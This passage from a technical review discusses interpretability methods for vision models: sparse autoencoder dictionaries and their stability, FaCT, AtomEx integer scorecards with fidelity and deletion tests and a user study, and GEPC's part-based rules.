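If the hypothesis is right, it also makes a unique list of concepts harder to find, because different groups can produce the same set of possible sums. For example, adding a number from 0 to 1 to a number from 0 to 2 can give any number from 0 to 3, but so can adding two numbers from 0 to 1.5. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises in general, so one layer's activations alone aren't enough to recover the groups. They suggest using earlier layers and attention weights to narrow down the possibilities.

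### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If a dictionary describes the network, training the SAE again from a different random start should produce roughly the same entries. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured this for DINOv2, CLIP and two language models. They pair the $m$ entries of one dictionary with those of another, one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity. With $\pi(j)$ for the partner of entry $j$, the score is

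$$\text{dictionary similarity}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(d_j,\,d'_{\pi(j)}\big).$$

Three pairs with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.6. A second measure asks whether paired entries are active on the same inputs, by correlating their activations. These are the averages for DINOv2 over nine settings, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 entries:

| Method | Dictionary similarity | Correlation of activations |
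|---|---|---|
| TopK (keeps the $k$ largest amounts) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK (shares the limit across a batch) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka (trains nested dictionaries) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search for the best amount of each dictionary entry for every patch feature. This avoids the double counting in the fur and ear example but makes training considerably slower. ConSDL also penalises similar entries that are active together.

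The usual remedy for instability is the archetypal SAE, which requires every entry to be a weighted average of real activations. Fel and colleagues used it for their 32,000 entries, with 128,000 cluster centres approximating the real activations. Choi and colleagues tried to include it in their comparison but found no settings at which it trained reliably, so there is no comparable stability figure for it. The DINOv2 dictionary is also more than twice as large as any they tested, and on CLIP, most methods produce less similar dictionaries as dictionary size increases.

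High similarity between dictionaries can also be misleading. Without the penalty on similar entries, ConSDL's dictionaries for CLIP were more similar (0.85, against 0.78 with the penalty), but about 5,600 of the 12,288 entries were near-duplicates. MP-SAE, which selects entries one at a time, almost matched ConSDL on dictionary similarity across the four networks (0.82 against 0.84). However, the correlation of its activations was only 0.49, compared with 0.78 for ConSDL, so its dictionaries had similar entries but activated them differently.

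Choi and colleagues tested whether repeatable dictionaries are also correct, using artificial data for which they knew the true dictionary. Methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to recover the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for the entries and 0.99 for the amounts. This is encouraging for the idea that a repeatable dictionary is the network's own, but the artificial data were built as sparse sums of dictionary entries, and real patch features may not have that structure.

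The researcher also chooses the number of entries, which changes what the dictionary contains. On CLIP, a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 entries has one for golden retrievers, while one with 12,288 entries has six related ones, including fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Across the four networks, 45–55% of the repeatable entries in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one. Both dictionaries may describe CLIP correctly at different levels of detail, but neither can be used to determine how many parts the network divides a retriever into.

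### Curved concepts and scattered patches

Some variation between runs may come from concepts whose activations lie along curved surfaces (manifolds) rather than single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies such concepts, which vary continuously, as colour and temperature do. An SAE can represent a circle with a few entries that span its plane, or with many entries that each respond to one stretch of the circle, much as InceptionV1's curve detectors each respond to one range of orientations. If twelve entries cover the circle this way, the first could start at any point on it, so two training runs could produce different dictionaries that are equally correct.

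In tests on artificial data with 48 known shapes, SAEs found the economical solution only when the number of active entries was about right. With too many active entries, the SAEs used a large, overlapping group of entries for each shape. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, and they also found it in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Entries for years often responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years. Such an entry means little without the others in its group. Bhalla and colleagues did not test image networks, but the smooth surfaces in DINOv2 suggest that dilution could occur there too.

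Neighbouring patches of an image usually show the same thing, but a standard SAE does not account for this. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling an image's patches, along with their descriptions, leaves the SAE's training loss unchanged. The loss can therefore be the same whether a "grass" entry covers a whole lawn or only scattered patches of it. The resulting activation maps often have holes, with different entries describing adjacent patches of the same surface.

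Their Spatial-SAE splits each amount into a smooth part $s$, which should agree with the neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. For the smooth part, the training loss includes a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the grass concept is active on three of four patches in a row. The pattern 1, 1, 1, 0 changes once and gets a penalty of 1, while 1, 0, 1, 1 changes twice and gets a penalty of 2. A standard SAE's sparsity penalty would be the same for both. The local part has the opposite penalty, which discourages it from spreading over whole regions.

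Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data. The researchers generated these data from smooth regions and local details, as their method assumes, so the high success rate is not surprising. On DINOv2, the method made entries match concepts and regions better with all four kinds of SAE tested, but lost some fine spatial detail. Cleaner maps make entries easier to name, but the method uses neighbouring patches to decide what a patch contains. This gives information another way to spread across the image, and a neat outline could make an entry look more local than it is.

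### Testing entries against bird attributes

CUB's attribute labels offer a more direct check on what the entries mean. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 and looked for the entries that best match each attribute. They score a match by $F_1$, which is 1 if the entry is active on exactly the photographs with the attribute:

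$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}.$$

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. An entry active on 50 of them and no others scores 100/150, or 0.67. Adding a second entry that covers another 40 raises the score to 180/190, or 0.95. Klotz and colleagues therefore also search for groups of up to three entries. In the main tests, on CLIP, groups consistently did better than single entries, which confirms that SAEs often split an attribute that people treat as one thing.

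Even a good match could be a coincidence of the dataset, for example if striped bellies are common only among birds photographed on water. So the researchers used an image generator to edit one attribute of a bird at a time, such as changing a solid belly to a striped one, and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off as expected. If the "striped" entries switch on in 40 of 100 edited pairs and off in 5, their net response is 0.35. If the "solid" entries switch on in 10 and off in 30, their net response is −0.20. The score is the first net response minus the second, or 0.55.

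Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. With TopK SAEs on CUB, matching improved up to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked much earlier and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an entry that matches a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, within a range of 128 to 4,096 entries. Their SAEs describe one vector per image, so the advice doesn't transfer directly to the 32,000-entry dictionary for DINOv2's patches, but it is a reason to test that dictionary in a similar way.

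All the SAEs also matched the attributes much less closely than linear classifiers trained on the same vectors with the labels. The networks therefore encode these attributes in a form that a linear classifier can read, and the dictionaries miss part of that information. Part of the gap could reflect differences between human categories and the networks', since the SAEs were trained without the labels.

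As a sanity check, the researchers replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations. This barely changed a popular score for whether an entry has a single meaning, which measures how similar the entry's most activating images are. The result also matters for other studies that use this score.

### From part entries to object entries

A dictionary lists concepts without saying how they combine, so it has entries for wings and for birds but no rule connecting them. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, try to learn that rule. Their LG-SAE trains one dictionary of 8,192 entries on patch features and another of 2,048 entries on whole-image vectors. A matrix $C$ then predicts the amounts of the image entries, $z_G$, from the average amounts of the patch entries over the image, $\bar z_L$:

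$$z_G\approx\max\big(0,\ C\bar z_L+b\big),\qquad C\ge 0.$$

If "wing" has an average amount of 0.1 and a link of 20 to "bird", and "beak" has an average amount of 0.02 and a link of 30, then the score for "bird" is 0.1 × 20 + 0.02 × 30 = 2.6 (with $b$ = 0). Averaging discards where each concept appears, which a CompositionalNet's layout would keep.

Training pushes most links to zero. For CLIP, 99.5% disappear, leaving roughly 84,000, or about 41 per image entry. This is far too many to read in full, but a person could read the links for a few objects.

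To test the links, Benou and Riklin Raviv used Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs labeled with 11 broad categories and 40 parts. They found the image entry that best matches each category and the patch entry that best matches each part, then checked which pairs the matrix links. They compared the results with those of a simpler method that links entries if they tend to be active in the same images.

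| Network and method | Links that are correct | True links found | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LG-SAE | 89.7% | 88.9% | 0.893 |
| CLIP, co-occurrence | 83.3% | 62.5% | 0.714 |
| DINOv2, LG-SAE | 73.2% | 75.0% | 0.741 |
| DINOv2, co-occurrence | 88.2% | 37.5% | 0.526 |

On CLIP, the learned links are clearly better. On DINOv2, they include twice as many of the true links, but more than a quarter of the learned links are wrong. The test covers only the 51 entries, out of thousands, that best match the labels, and the authors warn that links between entries with mixed meanings are less reliable.

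A correct link between "wing" and "bird" doesn't mean that the network recognises birds by their wings. Because of leakage, a "wing" entry from a late layer may already encode that the image shows a bird. The matrix could then link the two without describing how CLIP connected them.

In the intervention experiment, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a classifier on the image entries. With CLIP, it reached 78.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own vectors. They then reduced a part entry within the outline of that part. Suppressing "snake body" lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random entries had almost no effect. This shows that the links are specific and strong enough to matter in the new classifier. But the change reaches the classifier through the matrix $C$, without rerunning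 CLIP, so this experiment also leaves open whether CLIP itself uses the snake's body in this way.

In one study, 32 participants judged whether a highlighted region was a valid part of a named object. They accepted more of LG-SAE's links than of the co-occurrence method's, on ten links each. This tests whether the links agree with common sense, which a link can do even if the network doesn't use it.

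### Building the dictionary into the network

These doubts arise because the dictionary is separate from the network. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) make it part of the network. They object that each CRAFT concept belongs to a single class and isn't used to compute the answer, so its importance has to be estimated. FaCT places an SAE between two layers and passes only its reconstruction to the later layers, so whatever the dictionary fails to capture can't influence the answer.

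The layers before and after the SAE use an operation called B-cos. For a weight vector $w$ of length one and an input $x$, its output is

$$(w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(w,x)\rvert^{B-1}.$$

With $B=2$ and $w=(0.6, 0.8)$, the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as $w$, so the output is 5. The input (5, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with $w$, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A weighted sum of the input with weights (0.36, 0.48) also gives 1.8. For any particular input, a B-cos layer acts as a weighted sum, and so does a stack of such layers. FaCT's SAE encoder has no bias terms, which preserves this property.

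As a result, contributions add up exactly in both directions. If $U_{ik}$ is the amount of concept $k$ at position $i$, and $\tilde w^{\,c}_{ik}(U)$ is its effective weight for class $c$ in this image, the class score is

$$\text{score}_c=\sum_k\sum_i \tilde w^{\,c}_{ik}(U)\,U_{ik}.$$

The amount of each concept is also an exact sum of contributions from individual pixels. In one example, the concept "yellow", from an early layer, accounts for 4.3% of the score for school bus. A "wheel" concept from a later layer contributes to the scores for several kinds of vehicle, since all classes share the dictionary.

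FaCT shows well where the evidence for a concept comes from. If a concept that peaks on a wheel partly depends on the door, the door's pixels receive their share of the credit, which makes the leakage visible but doesn't prevent it. FaCT explains the combining rule less well. The effective weights depend on the image, so each sum is a local explanation. Only the dictionary and the layers around it stay fixed across images, and those layers are too complicated to read. FaCT also has to be trained as a B-cos network, so it can't explain an existing model such as DINOv2.

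Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use DINOv2 to compare the consistency of concepts across methods without part labels. For each photograph, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels responsible for a concept. They then measure how similar these averages are across photographs and subtract the similarity for a random map. FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods by this measure. But DINOv2's features at one location also carry information from elsewhere in the image, so a concept that moved from a dog's ear to its paw might still score fairly well.

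Participants in FaCT's user study found its concepts easier to interpret than those of the comparison methods, though ease of interpretation is a weaker standard than simulatability. Control groups helped the researchers assess the effect of the pixel-level pictures.

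## How AtomEx turns a trained classifier into an integer scorecard

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains an ordinary vision transformer that has already been trained, which FaCT can't do because it builds its dictionary into the network. AtomEx leaves the transformer's weights unchanged and fits a short scorecard to its decisions about one class. The card for "school bus" lists six kinds of image region, each with a minimum area and a number of points. If a photograph has enough points, the card classifies it as a school bus.

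PIP-Net's scoring sheet computes the network's answer. An AtomEx card only imitates the answer, so it can be wrong about the network.

### Sorting patches into groups

The classifier is ViT-B/16, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AtomEx takes the classifier's patch features just before the last attention layer, where they feed into the class token for the last time. The usual 14 × 14 grid is too coarse to outline an ear, so AtomEx runs the network on sixteen slightly shifted copies of the photograph and interleaves the results into a 56 × 56 grid.

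AtomEx then assigns each of the 3,136 positions to one of twenty groups. Each group has a prototype, and AtomEx picks the group whose prototype is closest in direction to the position's patch feature. The prototypes are the same for every photograph, so they can be part of a global explanation. Only ten of the groups can contribute to it. The other ten are discard groups for grass, sky and anything else that doesn't help.

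The prototypes start as cluster centres and improve during training. The training signal comes from a small CNN, the stand-in, which learns to reproduce the classifier's yes-or-no decisions about the class from maps of the ten usable groups. The stand-in can use only where the groups lie and how large they are, because it doesn't receive the pixels, the patch features or the class token.

The stand-in is also monotone. AtomEx multiplies each map by a learned coefficient that can be positive or negative, but every later weight is zero or positive and every later step preserves order. Moving a position from a discard group to a group with a positive coefficient therefore can't lower the score, and moving it to a group with a negative coefficient can't raise it. So each group counts either for or against the class, and that direction is the same in every photograph.

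A further penalty, total variation, discourages ragged regions by counting the places where neighbouring positions differ. Four positions in a 2 × 2 square have a boundary of 8 sides, while four scattered ones have 16. On twenty randomly chosen classes, the penalty reduced the area of the usable groups from 47% of the image to 18%, and the number of groups covering at least 1% of the image from ten to about six. The stand-in's agreement with the classifier hardly changed.

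That agreement is a poor measure of the quality of the groups. When Tredowicz and colleagues removed the discard groups, the stand-in for "beagle" still agreed with the classifier 98.6% of the time. But the share of its positive groups' area inside the box around the dog fell from 96% to 69%.

### Adding up the points

After training, AtomEx throws away the stand-in and keeps the prototypes. If group $k$ covers a share $a_k$ of the image, needs more than $m_k$ and is worth $p_k$ points, the card accepts the image when

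$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb 1[a_k>m_k]\ \ge\ T.$$

The main version uses only groups with positive coefficients. A fitting procedure tries different thresholds, uses logistic regression to find the best points for each, and rounds the points to whole numbers.

Training the card directly provides very little signal, because a small change in area has no effect on the score unless the area is near its threshold. When Tredowicz and colleagues tried this for beagles, the groups spread until they crossed their thresholds, and covered 32% of the image instead of 22%.

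Here is one of the resulting cards, applied to a beagle and to a black dog that the classifier doesn't label as a beagle. A photograph needs 6 points to count as a beagle.

| Group | Share needed | Points | Share in beagle photo | Share in black dog photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 0.64% | 5 | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Ears | 0.67% | 2 | 4.66% | 10.84% |
| Neck and back | 1.28% | 2 | 4.62% | 1.28% |
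| Paws and legs | 0.86% | 2 | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 4.82% | 2 | 4.21% | 0.19% |

The beagle gets 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, missing only the points for the muzzle, which count mainly in close-ups. The black dog gets 2 points for its ears and 2 for its back, which covers exactly the 40 grid positions required, for a total of 4. To classify an image as a beagle, the card requires the top of the head and one other group, or any three of the other groups.

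The school bus card requires 5 points. It gives 4 each for roof signs and lights, rows of windows, and yellow panels, and 2 each for wheels, dark glass, and road under the bus. A bus in one photograph scores 14. An ambulance gets 2 for its wheels and nothing for its dark glass, which covers too little of the image. Oddly, an image with only wheels, dark glass, and road would score 6 and count as a school bus.

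### What the groups respond to

People chose the names in the table by looking at the regions. The "top of the head" group covers almost none of the black dog's head, so it responds to something narrower than its name suggests. It may respond to a beagle's markings. It may also depend on the rest of the dog, because the patches have exchanged information eleven times by this layer, and a patch on the head could already encode that the animal is a beagle.

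Tredowicz and colleagues don't test for this kind of leakage, but another of their experiments suggests that it could matter. When they applied AtomEx to classifiers of heart ultrasound videos, they found groups that lay mostly on the black border around the scan. The border shows nothing, so these groups must reflect its shape, the general context, or information that attention brought in from elsewhere.

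Some groups clearly mark context. In two photographs that the classifier labels "paddle", no paddle is visible, and the positive groups lie on people's caps and along the boat.

The groups also depend somewhat on the training run. Three runs for school buses divided the bus in nearly the same way. For beagles, the muzzle group from one run had no counterpart in another, although both runs matched the classifier more than 99% of the time. As with the dictionaries for DINOv2, several descriptions can fit the same network about equally well.

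Each card covers one class and has its own groups. At about five groups per class, cards for all of ImageNet would have about 5,000 groups. Studying each group for one minute would take more than 80 hours. Even then, two cards could accept the same photograph, and neither would show which class the network scores higher.

### Fidelity on easy and hard photographs

Tredowicz and colleagues measure balanced fidelity, the average of the rates of agreement with the classifier on photographs it accepts and on those it rejects. For the twenty random classes, with three training runs each, the cards reach 98.4%, compared with 98.9% for the stand-ins. Of the 60 cards, 58 use between four and six groups.

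The 98.4% makes the cards look better than they are, because most of the rejected photographs are easy. The school bus test, for example, can barely distinguish a school bus detector from a vehicle detector. Its 4,102 rejected photographs were drawn at random from all of ImageNet, and only 82 show other road vehicles. A card that wrongly accepted all 82 but made no other mistakes would be wrong on 2% of the rejected photographs and still have a balanced fidelity of 99%.

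A harder test uses the five classes most similar to the target in the classifier's last layer. The cards reject only 62%, on average, of the photographs from these classes that the classifier rejects. The beagle cards reject 16%, so they accept most of the basset hounds, foxhounds and other dogs in this test. A fire engine gets 8 points on the school bus card for its windows, dark glass and wheels, although both the classifier and the stand-in reject it.

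Cards that only add points cannot count evidence against a class. Tredowicz and colleagues therefore also fitted two-sided cards, which subtract points for groups with negative coefficients. On one of these cards, the ambulance gets 2 points for its wheels and dark glass and loses 5 for negative groups. Two-sided cards reject 31% of the photographs in the harder beagle test but barely help on the random classes (63%). Their negative groups are also vague, each applying to between 31% and 97% of all test photographs.

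A decision tree with six tests on the same areas did better, rejecting 72% on the random classes, although it was less faithful on the ordinary test. A tree can test whether a group is absent, which positive cards and QPM's lists of five present features cannot do.

### Deleting a group from the photograph

If a card describes how the classifier works, removing a group should affect the card and the classifier in the same way. To test this, Tredowicz and colleagues replaced the pixels of one group with the corresponding pixels from another photograph. As a control, they did the same with a region of identical shape elsewhere in the image. They measured the classifier's margin, the score of the class minus the highest score of any other class.

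On average, deleting a positive group lowered the classifier's margin more than the control did. The margin fell by 0.99 for beagle photographs, compared with 0.42 for the control, and by 1.20 for school buses, compared with 0.54. The classifier's margin and the stand-in's score moved in the same direction in 72% of the beagle deletions and 77% of the school bus deletions.

The decisions agreed much less. Deleting one group changed the classifier's decision in 84 of 1,040 cases for beagles and 79 of 1,216 for school buses. The stand-in's decision also changed in only 2 of those 84 cases (2.4%) and 3 of those 79 (3.8%). The cards did as badly for beagles (2.4%) and slightly better for school buses (10.1%).

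This is because a typical beagle photograph has 6 points more than it needs, and no group on the beagle cards is worth more than 5. In the example above, deleting the top of the head would leave 11 − 5 = 6 points, still enough for a beagle. According to the card, deleting any one group from a typical photograph should not change the classifier's answer, but sometimes it does.

Pasting one positive school bus group into an unrelated photograph caused the opposite error, changing the card's decision to "school bus" in 14.1% of cases and the classifier's in 0.2%.

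When Tredowicz and colleagues trained the stand-in on the classifier's confidence instead of its yes-or-no decisions, it followed 12% of the changes but was no better at predicting which way the margin moved.

The stand-ins did much better on chest X-rays, where they reproduced 72% of the classifier's changes of decision for fluid around the lungs and 59% for fluid in the lungs after positive groups were deleted. Their balanced fidelity was 94% to 95%, lower than for beagles and school buses, so the stand-ins with higher fidelity were worse at predicting how the decision changes when the image does. One reason may be that the X-ray classifier has a separate output for each finding, so its "no" doesn't depend on which of 999 other classes scores highest. The two experiments also used different networks and kinds of image, which may also have contributed to the difference.

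### Agreeing with a network and describing it

High fidelity doesn't show that a stand-in uses the same evidence as the network, as with the stand-in that recognised ducks by the water around them. This problem predates AtomEx and isn't specific to images. *How do I fool you?* (2019) argues that an explanation can have perfect fidelity while using entirely different features from the model, if the two sets are correlated. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) discusses a linear stand-in for COMPAS, a program used in criminal justice to estimate the risk of reoffending. Race was important in the stand-in, but this doesn't show that it was important in COMPAS.

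In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared how much eleven language models agree on answers with how much they agree on reasons. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. For each pair of models, they calculated how much of the variation in one model's results could be predicted from the other's. The median was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models often being right. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap could reverse.

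The same thing probably inflates the fidelity of the AtomEx cards. Both the card and the classifier can distinguish a bus from a fish, so their agreement on such photographs is little evidence of how either does it.

Fidelity can also mislead people who use the stand-in to learn about the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear stand-ins to networks that predict numbers. Some had high fidelity but lost the network's accuracy advantage over a simple model, and several were less accurate than linear models trained directly on the data.

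Researchers disagree about whether to explain a black-box model with a simpler stand-in. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) defends stand-ins with an idea from the philosophy of science, that a theory has to fit all the available observations but need not be true of what lies behind them. By that standard, a stand-in need not describe the network's actual reasoning, but it has to reproduce every recorded decision, which a scorecard with 98.4% fidelity doesn't do.

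Tredowicz and colleagues describe the cards as stand-in explanations and don't claim to have recovered the mechanism. The card is still useful as a list of hypotheses, since it names regions that someone can delete to see what the network does.

### Predicting the classifier from its card

The user study comes close to testing whether a person can learn a network's rule once and then apply it. Earlier studies of ProtoPNet and IsoPartFormer showed people explanations of the photographs they had to judge. In this study, 30 participants studied a card with six solved examples and then predicted the classifier's answer for eight new photographs. They did this for three cards (prairie chicken, beagle and school bus), without being told which object each card was for.

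They predicted correctly for 60.4% of the 24 photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56.1% to 64.7%, so they had learned something. A person who applied the cards perfectly would have scored 87.5%, because the researchers included three photographs on which the card and the classifier disagree. The results varied widely by type of photograph:

| Photographs | Number | Card's answer | Classifier's answer | Participants who predicted the classifier |
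|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 9 | Yes | Yes | 79.3% |
| Look-alike that the classifier accepts | 3 | Yes | Yes | 63.3% |
| Look-alike that only the card accepts | 3 | Yes | No | 30.0% |
| Look-alike that both reject | 6 | No | No | 53.3% |
| Other object of the same kind | 3 | No | No | 45.6% |

The 79.3% is weak evidence that people used the cards. The solved examples could have shown them that the target was a school bus, and anyone who worked that out could say "yes" to school buses without counting points. The study had no control group that saw the examples without the points, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

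The look-alikes and other objects that both reject are a better test, because the card gives the right answer and recognising the general kind of object isn't enough. On these nine photographs, participants scored at about chance level.

Tredowicz and colleagues conclude from the 30.0% that participants followed the card instead of the classifier, because 70% answered "yes" where the card's result is "yes". That is plausible, but participants tended to answer "yes" anyway, doing so for 64.9% of all photographs and for 54.4% of the other objects that both the card and the classifier reject.

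Based on the figures in the table, participants' answers matched the card's on about 65% of the photographs, whereas correct use would give 100%. So most of their errors came from applying the card incorrectly, and only a few from the card's disagreements with the classifier. Adding the points is easy, but the user also has to recognise a group that has no exact definition and judge whether it covers 0.64% of the image. Participants found it hard to work out how the classifier decides, rating the ease at 2.5 out of 5.

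The study did not test memory, because participants could look back at the card at any time and answered straight after studying it. It also covered only three cards, and the deliberately large share of look-alikes made the task harder than it would be with ordinary photographs. For prairie chickens, the score of 56.7% was not significantly better than guessing. These results show that a short rule alone doesn't make a network predictable, though people might learn such a rule with more practice.

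### Rules made of labelled parts

In AtomEx, people name the groups afterwards. GEPC, the system in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, starts with parts that people have already named, such as "head" and "wing". For birds and cars, people labelled the parts in 15% of the photographs. For ImageNet, GEPC used PartImageNet's existing labels.

GEPC divides each unlabelled photograph into small segments and finds a similar labelled one. It uses features from several layers of a CNN to match the centre of each segment to a point in the labelled photograph, then copies that point's label. On PartImageNet, 84% of the copied labels were correct on average.

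AtomEx then looks for small sets of segments that are enough for the network's decision. A set qualifies if the network keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when everything else is blurred, and if no smaller set within it meets that threshold. One photograph can have several such sets. Replacing the segments with their labels turns each set into a rule, such as "head, wing and beak".

To get a global explanation, GEPC repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most photographs not yet covered. Suppose there are ten photographs of a bird species. "Head and beak" is enough in photographs 1 to 6, "head and wing" in 4 to 8, and "body and tail" in 8 to 10. GEPC picks "head and beak" first because it covers six. It picks "body and tail" next because that rule covers three of the remaining four, while "head and wing" covers only two. "Head and wing" comes last and adds only photograph 7.

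The researchers built the lists from 70% of the photographs and measured how many of the rest the lists covered. They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". These rules covered more photographs than plain lists of parts on CUB and the car photographs, but not on ImageNet. An AtomEx card can't express such a rule, because it counts only areas.

GEPC's one advantage over AtomEx as a description of the network is that every rule comes from an experiment in which the classifier's prediction stayed the same with only the rule's parts in focus. However, blurred photographs are unusual inputs, and a rule doesn't specify what about the head matters.

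GEPC's coverage is a weaker measure than AtomEx's fidelity because it doesn't measure whether a rule also fits other classes. The rule "head, wing and beak" could cover every photograph of an albatross and every photograph of a gull. The researchers acknowledge that the same explanation might hold for several classes, and they don't present the rules as a substitute for the network. The albatross rules show which parts can be enough for the network to give that answer, but a reader couldn't use them to predict whether it will call a new bird an albatross.
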